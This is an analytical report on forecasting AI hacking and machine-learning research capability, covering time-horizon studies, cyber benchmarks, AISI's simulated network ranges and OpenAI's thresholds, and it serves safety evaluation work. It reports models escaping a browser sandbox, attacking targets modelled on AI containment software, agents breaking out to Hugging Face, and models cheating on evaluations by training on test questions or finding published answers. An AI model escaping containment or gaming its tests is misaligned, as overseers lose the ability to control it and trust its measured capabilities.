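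Going from six minutes to 3.1 hours takes almost five doublings. That would take about 25 months at Peters's rate and 28 at the faster of Lyptus's rates, but only about eight months separate the newest models in the two studies. Most of the jump must therefore come from changes in the measurement. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, an unsigned summary of the Lyptus study, lists longer task times than Peters did, which suggests where the measurement changed. Peters put the InterCode exercises at between ten seconds and ten minutes, while the summary puts them at 4.5 to 41 minutes. The shortest CyBench task went from 2 minutes to 37. Lyptus may have selected different tasks from each benchmark, but even on the same tasks, a model gets a much longer horizon if those tasks are counted as longer. A 2025 horizon from Peters and a 2026 horizon from Lyptus are therefore not comparable enough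 to plot on one trend line.

Lyptus also tested GLM-5, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. It was 5.7 months behind the closed frontier, equal to one doubling time on the faster trend. If that lag is typical, people will be able to run the same capability without the developer's safeguards less than six months after any date calculated for the best closed models. However, one model is weak evidence for a typical lag.

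### The AI Security Institute's estimates

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) maintains its own set of hacking tasks, called the narrow cyber suite. Each task asks the model to find and exploit a weakness in a self-contained target, using skills such as reverse engineering or attacking a web application. AISI timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest, according to *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026). Its agent has a simple setup and 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI mainly reports the length of task at which a model succeeds 80 percent of the time, which was 16 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

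In November 2025 AISI estimated a doubling time of eight months, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* gave the same figure publicly for performance "in some areas". By February 2026 the estimate was 4.7 months, measured from the arrival of reasoning models in late 2024. When AISI recalculated the newer figure leaving out one model at a time, it stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so no single model was responsible for it. This check does not test the effect of the choice of tasks, which affects every model's score at once.

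Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then performed well above both of AISI's trends. The suite had six tasks of 8 to 12 hours. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five on every attempt, and solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the token cap. AISI could no longer tell at what task length these models would begin to fail, so its estimates of their time horizons have very wide upper error bars.

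Starting from Sonnet 4.5's 80 percent horizon of 16 minutes in September 2025, a doubling every 4.7 months would give a horizon of eight hours around August 2027. Two models were solving nearly every task of that length by May 2026, so the forecast was clearly too slow. The gap may be less than the full 15 months, because success on six tasks is not the same as a fitted horizon and Sonnet 4.5 may have been below the trend line when it came out.

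Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* (June 2026) reached a more moderate result without using the time tasks take humans. The research group, which tracks AI progress, combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index and fitted a straight line to scores since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that line and GPT-5.5 only two to three. These gaps fit an unusually large jump by one model at least as well as faster progress across the industry, and in May AISI left open which of the two explained its own results. Later progress makes an isolated jump less likely. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), OpenAI's newest models broke into a far better protected simulated network than the one Mythos Preview had completed in April.

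### Why the doubling times differ

| Study | Human times | Limit per task | Success rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peters, July 2025 | Mostly estimates, many with AI help; competition records for 40 tasks | 15 or 25 tool calls on capture-the-flag tasks | 50% | About 5 months since 2019 |
| Lyptus, 2026 | Estimates calibrated by ten professionals | 2 million tokens | 50% | 9.8 months since 2019; 5.7 since 2024 |
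| AISI, November 2025 and February 2026 | Over a third timed, the rest expert estimates | 2.5 million tokens | 80% (50% also in November) | 8 months, then 4.7 since late 2024 |

The starting year explains most of the spread in doubling times within the Lyptus study. Progress was slower before 2024, so a trend line that includes those years is flatter, as in METR's software data. AISI's estimate of 4.7 months uses data that start later still. AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's software results over nearly the same period, also at 80 percent success. Hacking and software abilities therefore appear to improve at similar rates when the starting dates match.

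Peters found a doubling time of five months and Lyptus found 9.8 months. The difference seems to come from how the studies scored the oldest models, not from the starting year, since both trends begin with GPT-2. Lyptus's chart, as The Decoder describes it, puts GPT-2 at about 30 seconds. Extending Peters's trend back from six minutes to GPT-2 gives about 0.03 seconds, far less than the shortest task in that study. Peters's line therefore climbs more steeply, even though it ends lower. The speed of progress from GPT-2 to GPT-3 hardly matters for a forecast in 2026, so trends fitted to shorter, more recent periods are the better guide.

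There is little evidence that the doubling time changes when the required success rate is 80 percent instead of 50. AISI's November estimate was eight months at both levels. A forecaster can therefore use, with some caution, the doubling time from a study that set a different success rate, but cannot use its time horizon.

Errors in the human times affect the doubling time only if they vary with task length, and the differences between Peters's times and those reported for Lyptus were far from uniform. For InterCode, the shortest time rose 27-fold and the longest only fourfold. For CyBench, the shortest rose about 19-fold, while the longest fell from 25 hours to 6.3. Revisions like these compress some parts of the scale and stretch others, so they can change the apparent speed of progress as well as its level. AISI's timed tasks are a better basis for estimating the trend, but the institute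 has only a few human timings for its six longest tasks, which matter most for estimating when an inability claim will lapse.

Peters also thought that many of the tasks had almost certainly appeared in models' training data, because the benchmarks are public. Peters several times caught models searching the web for published solutions, and then cut off their web access. Contamination raises scores, and it would also make progress look faster if newer models had seen more of the solutions than older ones. Nobody has measured whether they have for these tasks.

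### What a larger token budget does

The Decoder reports that GPT-5.3 Codex's time horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when it had ten million tokens per task instead of two million. That increase is 1.8 doublings, or ten months of progress on the faster Lyptus trend. Lyptus concluded that it was probably still underestimating the rate of progress.

The 10.5-hour estimate is less reliable than the 3.1-hour one. According to the unsigned summary, Lyptus used the larger budget only on tasks that GPT-5.3 Codex had failed. Rerunning only failed tasks can't lower the score, and can raise it by chance even if the extra tokens don't help. For example, a model that solves a task half the time would have a 75 percent chance of success overall if it got a second try after a failure. The longest human time in any of the seven benchmarks is 6.8 hours, according to the same summary, so the 10.5 hours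 comes from extending the fitted curve past the longest task. Still, larger budgets clearly do raise horizon estimates. In separate work on token budgets, AISI found that the increase was substantial and concluded that estimates made with smaller budgets had been too low.

Token budgets can also distort the doubling time. When AISI tested models on simulated networks with up to 100 million tokens, performance was still rising at that limit, and recent models gained the most from larger budgets. If the same is true of shorter tasks, a fixed cap holds back each new generation more than the last, so the true doubling time is shorter than the measured one. Comparing the newest model on a large budget with older models on a small one has the opposite effect, making progress look faster than it is.

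AISI keeps the cap of 2.5 million tokens because, without it, models succeed too often for the institute to calculate a horizon. The cap is reasonable for comparing models over time, but an inability claim requires full elicitation, and a well-funded attacker will not stop at that limit. A horizon measured under a tight cap is therefore useful for estimating the doubling time but a poor choice for H₀, the starting horizon in the date formula.

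### From three hours to forty

Suppose a forecast made in February 2026 starts from GPT-5.3 Codex, released that month, and estimates when the best model's 50 percent horizon will reach 40 hours. The 40-hour target is illustrative, and no developer has made it a threshold. Reaching it takes log₂(40/3.1), or 3.7, doublings from a starting horizon of 3.1 hours, and 1.9 doublings from 10.5 hours. The table gives the results for both Lyptus rates and for AISI's February rate, which is based on a different set of tasks and an 80 percent success rate.

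| Starting horizon | 9.8 months per doubling | 5.7 months | 4.7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 hours (2 million tokens) | February 2029 (36 months) | November 2027 (21 months) | July 2027 (17 months) |
| 10.5 hours (10 million tokens) | September 2027 (19 months) | January 2027 (11 months) | November 2026 (9 months) |

At 5.7 months per doubling, the larger budget makes the date ten months earlier, a bigger change than switching to AISI's faster rate. The second row assumes that future models will gain as much from extra tokens as GPT-5.3 Codex did. If they gain more, the dates in that row are still too late. Requiring 80 percent success instead of 50 would delay the date by more than 13 months at the 5.7-month rate, if the gap between the two horizons were as wide as METR found for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

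OpenAI announced its Critical finding for Astra on 1 September 2026, less than seven months after the starting point and before every date in the table. A forecast that used 40 hours as a stand-in for Critical would have been 14 months late with the smaller budget and the 5.7-month rate, and four months late with the larger budget. Even a four-month error is serious for a company that needs months to build safeguards.

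The miss does not show that the trend failed, because the 40-hour threshold was arbitrary. On the 5.7-month trend, the best horizon on 1 September would have been about 7 hours with two million tokens or 24 hours with ten million. A forecaster who had chosen the threshold that matched the token budget would have got the date exactly right, largely by luck. The results for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 are better evidence against the trend, because they show models ahead of it on timed tasks regardless of the threshold. If progress had jumped seven months ahead, as Epoch AI's index suggests for Mythos Preview, and then continued at the old pace, the forecast date would move from November 2027 to April 2027, which is still seven months after OpenAI's finding.

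OpenAI also based its judgment of Astra on exploit benchmarks and expert assessments rather than task length. In the assessments, the model found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. Most tasks in the horizon studies have a solution that a person has already found. A model could get good at long tasks of that kind without being able to find new flaws in well-defended software, or could find such flaws quickly by searching in ways no human would have time for. AISI says that its trend does not show "when AI will reach any particular capability threshold".

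The mismatch is clearer at the lower threshold. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex* system card says the company was treating the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule that level out. One inability claim had therefore already lapsed at the example's starting point, where the measured horizon was about three hours. The Critical finding came 1.2 doublings later at the 5.7-month rate, which is only a 2.3-fold increase in task length. That is a small step between a model that might remove bottlenecks for human attackers and one that finds and exploits unknown flaws in hardened systems by itself. Either capability grew much faster than the trend in those months, or task length is a poor measure of the distance between the two thresholds.

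## Hacking benchmarks and simulated networks

Developers have based their inability claims about hacking mainly on test scores, not on task length. Between 2024 and 2026, models went from failing most hacking tests to passing nearly all of the older ones, so those tests no longer supported the claims. Developers and governments built harder tests, but some of these also stopped supporting the claims as soon as a strong model took them.

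### How capture-the-flag scores stopped reassuring anyone

The clearest record comes from Cybench, the set of 40 problems that Peters and Lyptus also used. In *Cybench*, Zhang, Perry and colleagues (2024) took the problems from four professional-level competitions and tested the leading models of the day on them. The best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved 17.5 percent without hints. None of the models solved a problem that had taken the fastest human team more than 11 minutes. The researchers published their code and full details of the runs, and explained the decision with an inability claim that was well supported at the time, writing on the Cybench website that "our testing did not reveal significant risks".

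| Model | Release | Cybench problems solved, one attempt each |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | March 2024 | 10% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 17.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 20% |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 89% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 100% |

The first five scores come from the public leaderboard, and the website TakeoverBench keeps a dated copy of it. The last two come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic ran only 35 of the problems and averaged 30 attempts at each, so some of the jump from 55 to 89 percent may come from the change in setup. Mythos Preview solved every problem on every attempt, and Anthropic considers the benchmark saturated.

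The table counts one attempt per problem, but an attacker can try again. In Anthropic's *Building AI for cyber defenders* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 35.9 percent of the problems when it had ten attempts at each, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 76.5 percent. An attacker who made ten attempts at each problem with the best Claude model of February 2025 could therefore have roughly matched a score that the leaderboard first recorded in May.

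Before April 2025, no model could complete any of AISI's expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, the hardest in its set. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded 73 percent of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. At the end of that month, AISI published rates of 71.4 percent for GPT-5.5 and 68.6 percent for Mythos Preview, as Digital Today reported, which made the two models look about equal. Epoch AI later found that Mythos Preview was much better at turning known flaws into working attacks. Many of the early tests comparing the models were too close to saturation to show the difference.

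OpenAI tested models on professional-level capture-the-flag problems from NYU CTF and scored them by the chance that at least one of twelve attempts would succeed. It also used CVE-Bench, in which models had to attack web applications without seeing the source code or a description of the flaw. OpenAI used both tests to judge whether a model reached the High level. In its system card for GPT-6 Astra, it retired them as saturated.

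### The tests that replaced them

None of the retired tests could provide the evidence about Critical that OpenAI needed for Astra. OpenAI therefore adopted four public benchmarks, built two of its own, had its experts supervise trials on real software, and hired an outside company, Irregular, to run further tests.

One of the public benchmarks, ExploitBench, contains 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model receives the source code, a short description of each flaw and the patch that fixed it, and must build an attack. The benchmark gives partial credit for 16 intermediate capabilities and full credit for running arbitrary code in any of five attempts. Astra scored 100 percent, even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tried.

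OpenAI suspected that this perfect score was inflated because Astra might have learned about the flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the intended flaw, then recalled a different one and succeeded with that. OpenAI therefore assembled a new set of 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's knowledge cutoff, so Astra could not have memorized them in training. OpenAI reported that Astra achieved code execution on this set much more often than OpenAI's earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used far fewer tokens. Astra also found and used two flaws unknown to V8's maintainers.

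ExploitGym is larger and stricter. Its 869 challenges cover ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel, and a model gets credit only if it runs code on the target through the intended flaw. OpenAI kept the test environment offline, partly to make escape harder, because agents attempting ExploitGym had earlier broken into Hugging Face. Astra again did better than Sol with fewer tokens. The benchmark's designers told Epoch AI that perhaps 60 to 70 percent of the flaws in a slightly larger version allowed code execution. A model could therefore saturate ExploitGym at about 65 percent, even though that score would appear to leave plenty of room for improvement.

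Astra almost saturated SRE-Bench, another of the tests, the first time the benchmark appeared in an OpenAI system card. Models must work out how compiled programs function without their source code, and the benchmark's designers wrote the programs privately to avoid contamination. With four attempts per challenge, Astra solved 99.2 percent and Sol solved 68.7 percent. Astra scored lower on OpenAI's internal Sandbox Bench, succeeding on ten of 22 targets, while Sol succeeded on one. The targets are modelled on software that OpenAI uses to contain its own models, and all but one involve a zero-day.

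The expert-supervised trials came closest to the Critical definition. OpenAI gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and an operating-system kernel, standard research tools, web access and up to 64 subagents (copies working on parts of the job). The experts could intervene for safety and check the results, but could not suggest ideas or steer the research. That made the task harder, because human researchers normally stop an agent from following dead ends.

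After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack that escaped the browser's sandbox. The experts then found that their test version lacked some of the protections in the public release, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack, which took another 12 hours. On the other target, an operating system, Astra went from an ordinary user account to full control within 12 hours. OpenAI withheld the products' names because the flaws might remain unpatched, so outsiders cannot judge how hardened the targets were. Two targets also fall short of the "many" in OpenAI's definition, although the company concluded that Astra met it.

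Irregular's results were more mixed. Its FrontierCyber suite gives models goals to achieve against current commercial software and hardware, without planting any flaws. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and Sol solved 34. Astra found new flaws in widely used databases, browsers and mobile devices. But neither model solved any of the seven challenges in the top "Elite" tier, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. In its browser example, Irregular had switched off the sandbox that Astra escaped in OpenAI's trial.

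The Elite result is weak evidence of inability, because a model that could solve a quarter of such challenges would still fail all seven about 13 percent of the time. Irregular's predicted difficulty also matched the models' results poorly. Sol solved 14 percent of the Easy challenges, 15 percent of the Medium ones and 17 percent of the Hard ones, and Astra did better on Hard (39 percent) than on Medium (30 percent). If the lower tiers don't rank difficulty for a model, there is little reason to assume that the top tier is beyond its ability.

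Astra's lack of success on fully hardened targets in Irregular's tests is harder to dismiss, because it bears directly on the definition of Critical. This result conflicts with OpenAI's own trials unless the targets or the effort differed. Irregular ran its tests without public internet access, while OpenAI's trials allowed web access and dozens of subagents at the highest reasoning effort. Astra may have needed that support. Irregular may also have used a stricter standard for "fully hardened" than OpenAI did for "hardened".

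### The AI Security Institute's simulated networks

Finding one flaw is only part of an intrusion, which can take dozens of steps across many machines. AISI therefore began building cyber ranges, simulated networks on which a model can attempt a whole attack. In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Ghanem (2025) explained that capture-the-flag tasks were too simple and unrealistic for this purpose and represented defensive monitoring poorly.

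The Last Ones, a small company network, was the first range that any model beat. The attack has 32 steps, from scouting the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours. In AISI's tests in April 2026, Mythos Preview completed the attack in three of ten runs and averaged 22 steps across all ten. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16 and never finished. Each run could use up to 100 million tokens. The network had no active defenders, and actions that would have set off alerts carried no penalty. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

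In April, Mythos Preview failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. In May, AISI reported that a newer version of the model completed Cooling Tower in three of ten runs and The Last Ones in six of ten. A safety case that relies on tests of one version can therefore fail for a later version, even if the developer never announces a new release.

AISI then spent about five months building Zero Energy, a much harder range, with help from the security company SpecterOps. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed its security design. The network belongs to a fictional company doing sensitive research and has separate corporate, management and research sections, with automated protection on its machines. Unlike the earlier ranges, it has no planted route for the attacker to find. AISI told the models only their goal, to gain administrative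 control of the research section.

In results that AISI published on 1 December 2026, GPT-6 Astra solved Zero Energy in all 11 of its completed runs and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12, while GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*). GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI saw the models form hypotheses, test them with experiments and write their own tools, behavior it had not seen on its earlier ranges.

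A misconfigured router made the test easier than AISI intended. It let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones, according to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026). The results are therefore poor evidence about whether the models can get through the outer defences, but they still show that the models could take over a hardened network from the inside. If many of the 23 successful runs relied on the same mistake, they are also weaker evidence of how reliably the models would beat other networks.

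Other conditions helped the models. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and a set of Windows protections that did not work well in the simulation. The software lacked the latest security updates, and no security team watched the network or responded to the attack.

### Missing defenders and limited budgets

These omissions support the sceptical view that tests without defenders overstate what models could do to a real organisation. A security team that notices an intruder can disconnect machines, change passwords and close the route in use. Alias Robotics' *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense* reports that when an automated defender changed the rules during an attack, attackers' success rates fell to between 0 and 55 percent. Alias Robotics promotes defensive software of this kind, so its figures need independent confirmation. Irregular's results also support the sceptical view.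 On its shorter tasks, Astra succeeded every time at exploiting flaws and at simulated network attacks. At avoiding detection, the skill that matters most against defenders, it succeeded only 52 percent of the time, barely up from Sol's 51 percent.

Cheating can also inflate scores. In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. A model that finds the answer through a flaw in the test has shown some ingenuity, but not necessarily the skill the evaluators wanted to measure.

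The opposite reading is that tests with limited budgets understate what models can do, as AISI found on its ranges. In another of Anthropic's tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reproduced known flaws in 28.9 percent of programs with a limit of $2 per flaw. With 30 attempts per flaw and no such limit, it reproduced them in 66.7 percent, for about $45 per flaw. It found previously unknown flaws in 5 percent of programs with one attempt and in more than 33 percent with 30. A criminal expecting a large ransom would pay $45 per flaw, and would also pay for several runs like those on Zero Energy.

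Supporting software matters as much as money. Booz Allen, an American defence contractor, tested 18 models on a live network, and only Claude Mythos completed the attack. Constantin's *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (2026) reports that cheap software built around the models then closed the gap. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) concludes that testing models in isolation materially understates the risk. The company has an interest in alarming its customers, but the result agrees with AISI's view that better software or a human guide could have improved performance on Zero Energy. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* adds that one model used progress another model had made earlier, which testing one model at a time would miss.

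Both readings can be right, because they concern different parts of a test, but the budget is the more serious problem for an inability claim. Leaving out defenders makes a test easier, so a model that fails anyway would probably fail against a defended network too, which makes a developer's claim of inability more cautious. A tight budget weakens the claim, because a model may fail only for lack of tokens.

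Once a model succeeds in a simulation, the lack of defenders there matters more, because the question is then whether the model could repeat the success on a real network. The sceptics have a good case against applying AISI's results to a bank with a round-the-clock security team, but a weaker case that the inability claim survives. OpenAI's Critical definition refers to hardened systems and hardened targets, and does not mention defenders who respond during an attack. Many organisations have no such defenders. Real networks also contain old equipment and careless users, which give an attacker more ways in and are absent from Zero Energy.

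Tests with active defenders would settle more of this. RAND expects them to be much more complex and expensive than current tests. AISI announced in April that it planned ranges with active monitoring and real-time responses to attacks, but as of July it still described its ranges as lacking active defenders, defensive tools and penalties for triggering alerts. Zero Energy added defensive tools, but not people or AI systems that respond to attacks.

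### Whether scores could have predicted the jump

AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected Zero Energy "to hold for a lot longer". The range was new, and its results went straight from no successes for Sol to complete success for both Astra models, so there were no intermediate scores that could have corrected that expectation by showing a trend.

Part of the suddenness arises because a modest, steady improvement in reliability can look like a leap when evaluators count only complete successes on long attacks. Suppose an attack has 32 steps, each with the same chance of success p, and any failure ends the run. The chance of completing it is then p³². At 90 percent per step, a model finishes 3 percent of its runs. At 95 percent it finishes 19 percent, and at 99 percent it finishes 72 percent.

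Partial progress gives earlier warning. Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps on The Last Ones, which corresponds to a per-step success rate, p, of about 95 percent and implies that it should have finished about a fifth of its runs. It finished none of ten, which would happen about one time in ten even if that estimate were right. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps, which implies that it should have finished 46 percent of its runs, but it finished 30 percent. The formula is too optimistic, probably because some steps are much harder than others. Even so, someone who saw Opus 4.6 get halfway in February would have had good reason to expect a complete attack soon.

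On ExploitBench, too, counting only finished attacks would have hidden most of the early progress. In results Anthropic published in spring 2026, every language model could trigger the flaws, but only models from Opus 4.6 onwards made progress on the harder stages of building an attack. Astra completed all 41 the same year.

Cybench has a longer series of scores, so a forecast was possible, but the date depended heavily on the starting model. In September 2025 the best score was 55 percent. A straight line to that score from Claude 3 Opus, released in March 2024, would have reached 100 percent in April 2027. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Opus 4.1 both scored 38 percent, but a line from Opus 4, released in May 2025, would have reached 100 percent in September 2026, while a line from Opus 4.1, released in August 2025, would have reached it in February 2026. The February 2026 date was correct, but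 there was nothing in the scores to indicate which line to trust, and Anthropic's later change to its setup makes even this success uncertain.

Irregular's CyScenarioBench, which tests long attacks with many stages, is the best case for forecasting from scores. Mythos Preview completed 29 percent of its runs in April 2026, and Mythos 5 completed 37 percent in June. Extending that line to September gives just under 50 percent, and Astra reached 59 percent. Two models from one company are weak evidence of a trend, but the error was small because scores were not yet close to 0 or 100 percent. The forecast would have helped little with Zero Energy, because nobody knew what CyScenarioBench score would correspond to beating a hardened network.

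AISI could count steps on The Last Ones because it had designed the attack route. On a range without a planted route, evaluators have no predefined steps to count. They can still record milestones, such as control of one section of the network, but the more closely a test resembles a real network, the less its designers know in advance what partial progress will look like.

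## Tests on machine-learning research tasks

Tests of AI research rarely use all-or-nothing scoring, which made the result on Zero Energy so hard to foresee. A model scores higher the more it speeds up a training program, for example, so forecasters usually have a trend to extend. They have more difficulty judging how well a high score on tasks lasting hours predicts success on research projects lasting months.

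### Four public benchmarks

METR built RE-Bench, a set of seven open-ended engineering problems, to compare models with human experts who have the same amount of time (Wijk, Lin, Becker and colleagues, 2024). One problem is to make low-level code run faster on a graphics chip. Another is to predict the best settings for a large training run from much smaller experiments. Each problem comes with a working but poor starting solution, which scores 0. METR's own strong solution scores 1, and higher scores are possible.

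METR collected 71 eight-hour attempts from 61 experts. They made some progress in 82 percent of attempts and matched or beat METR's solution in 24 percent. When both had a total of two hours per problem, the best AI agents of 2024 scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were narrowly ahead. With 32 hours, split across several attempts with only the best one counted, the experts scored twice as high as the agents. The agents could produce and test solutions more than ten times faster than people, but they gained less from extra time. Whether the same models looked better or worse than experts therefore depended on the time budget, and the 32-hour result would have supported an inability claim much more strongly than the two-hour result.

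*PaperBench*, by Starace, Jaffe, Sherburn and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI, showed a similar reversal. It tested whether models could replicate 20 recent machine-learning papers from scratch, writing the code and running the experiments. The papers' authors helped divide the replications into 8,316 small steps, which an AI judge graded because an expert would need tens of hours per paper. The best agent, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged 21 percent. On three of the papers, OpenAI also tested people who had or were studying for doctorates in machine learning. Its o1 model led at first, but the people overtook it after about a day. After 48 hours, the best of three human attempts averaged 41 percent, against 27 percent for o1. *PAPERBENCHX* (2026) has since extended this kind of test to other sciences.

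MLE-bench uses 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate machine-learning model for a given dataset. Chan, Chowdhury, Jaffe and colleagues (2024), also at OpenAI, compared each model's entry with the competition's original leaderboard. Their best agent, using o1-preview, earned at least a bronze medal in 16.9 percent of competitions with one attempt and in 34.1 percent with eight. The comparison with people is looser than in RE-Bench because the agents had 24 hours, while human competitors often had months. Some of those competitors also worked years earlier, with weaker tools. Many winning solutions are public, so the models may have been trained on them.

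*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar, Prabhu and colleagues, 2026) tests a larger part of an AI developer's work. Post-training turns a base model, which only continues text, into a useful assistant. Each agent got a small base model, one H100 (a powerful AI chip) and ten hours to raise the model's score on a chosen benchmark by any legitimate method. The best agent, using Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 23.2 percent, while the versions post-trained by the base models' own developers averaged 51.1 percent.

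That comparison is hard to interpret. The developers had far more time and computing power, but they were building general assistants, while the agents had to improve only one score. On one test of software tool use, an agent raised a small Google model to 89 percent, compared with 67 percent for Google's own version. Some agents also cheated by training on the test questions or by submitting a finished model they had downloaded.

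### OpenAI's tests and the High threshold

OpenAI adapted two of these benchmarks and added three other tests to make the suite it now uses to judge AI self-improvement. OpenAI introduced the suite with GPT-5.6 in July 2026. One of the older tests was becoming saturated, and another turned out to contain problems that no model could have solved under the test conditions.

| Test | Task | Score |
|---|---|---|
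| Internal Research Debugging | Find and fix 41 real bugs from OpenAI's own experiments, each of which took experienced researchers hours to days | Share of bugs solved |
| KernelGen 1P | Write kernels, the low-level programs that carry out calculations on a chip, for OpenAI's own hardware | Correctness, and speed compared with a baseline |
| NanoGPT | Train a small language model to a set quality as fast as possible on one H100 | Share of the baseline training time saved |
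| PostTrainBench Lite | Improve one of three small base models on one of four benchmarks within five hours | Share of the gap to the developer's post-trained version that the agent closes |
| MLE-Bench Revised | Solve 72 Kaggle-style problems, some from 2025 and 2026 | Percentile rank among strong solutions generated with extra computing power |

None of the GPT-5.6 models reached OpenAI's High capability level in this domain, according to the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). In September, GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol at debugging and small-scale training, and OpenAI called its kernel work strong. GPT-6 Astra solved 32 of the 41 bugs (78 percent), still below OpenAI's indicative threshold for High.

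That score placed Astra close to the threshold. Solving 32 bugs was not enough, so the threshold must have been between 33 and 41, and a later model needed to solve one to nine more. The test is also so small that a model of the same ability could easily solve three more bugs on a fresh set. If the 41 bugs are a random sample of those that OpenAI's researchers encounter, the 95 percent confidence interval for Astra's true success rate is about 63 to 88 percent.

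OpenAI judged in November that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached High and that GPT-6.2 Sol, released the same day, had not. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) considered Astra's rating unsurprising, and the September score supports that view. But the rating does not necessarily mean that Astra met a threshold on the debugging test. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates the tests used to assess High from those included for information, and the company's Safety Advisory Group does not rely on scores alone. The difference between the two models' ratings also matters less for AI research than it would for hacking, because OpenAI's own researchers can use the stronger model.

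The other tests provide less evidence about how close a model is to an expert. MLE-Bench Revised takes its reference solutions from an automated system, so a model's percentile no longer measures how it compares with human competitors. The change was reasonable, since OpenAI needed to replace tasks that had become too easy, but it removed the human standard that made the original benchmark useful for forecasting.

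PostTrainBench Lite has a ceiling. Its score is

(S_agent − S_base) / (S_tuned − S_base),

limited to values between 0 and 1. If the base model scores 10 percent, the developer's version 60 percent and the agent's version 35 percent, the agent gets 0.5. An agent that reaches 60 percent gets 1, and so does one that reaches 90 percent. The test can therefore show that agents have caught up with the developers' versions, but not how far they have gone past them.

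### From a score to a date

Forecasters who use such scores first estimate when a model will match human experts on the test, and then how much longer it will take to automate research.

The first estimate usually comes from a curve fitted to past scores. A straight line is the simplest choice, but it eventually passes 100 percent. A logistic curve avoids this by assuming that the logarithm of the odds of success rises steadily with time:

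ln(S / (1 − S)) = a + bt

Here S is the score as a fraction, t is time and b is the rate of progress. On PostTrainBench, Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in late September 2025, scored 9.9 percent, and Claude Opus 4.6, released in early February 2026, scored 23.2 percent. Two scores aren't enough to tell which curve is right, and the choice affects the forecast. A straight line through the two scores reaches 51.1 percent, the score of the developers' versions, in early November 2026, while a logistic curve reaches it in mid-July.

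The scale of the score can also mislead forecasters. On NanoGPT, the best human solution scores 72.38 percent, which means it cuts training time to 27.62 percent of the baseline, a 3.6-fold speed-up. A model that halved that training time would score only 86.19 percent. Each doubling of training speed adds half as many points as the one before, so repeated doublings look like slowing progress. Forecasters would do better to convert the score, S, back into a speed-up, 1/(1 − S), and extrapolate that.

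A different weakness of composite indices is that forecasting a date from them requires knowing which score corresponds to High. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #77*, GPT-5.6 scored 16.2 points higher than GPT-5.5 on OpenAI's Recursive Self-Improvement Index, which measures how well models can contribute to building their successors. Dividing those points by the time between the two releases gives a rate of progress but not the date a model will reach High, and GPT-5.6 was still below that level after the gain.

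The second estimate, of the gap between the test and real research, depends much more on judgement. The best-known attempt is the timelines forecast that Eli Lifland, Nikola Jurkovic and the forecasting company FutureSearch published in 2025 with *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress. One of its models starts from the date when AI agents match the best human experts on RE-Bench. It then adds time for each skill that agents would still need before they could do all the coding in AI research, such as handling large, complex codebases and working without feedback from others.

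Estimates of this kind are sensitive to whether the gaps close one after another or together. Suppose four abilities are missing and each will take six months to develop. If developers work on them in sequence, automation comes two years after models pass the test, but if all four improve at once, it comes after only six months. That 18-month difference is far larger than the one between the two curves for PostTrainBench, which is less than four months. Improving all four at once seems somewhat more realistic, since each new model tends to be better at many things, but an ability that nobody can measure or train for could lag well behind the others.

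According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI said in September that it had achieved an "automated research intern", which carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. Its target for an automated researcher that can set its own questions is March 2028, which implies a gap of 18 months. A company's target is weak evidence of how long something will take, and OpenAI chose both definitions. Still, OpenAI announced the intern in the same month that it rated GPT-6 Astra below High, so meeting one standard for useful research help evidently did not settle whether the model met another.

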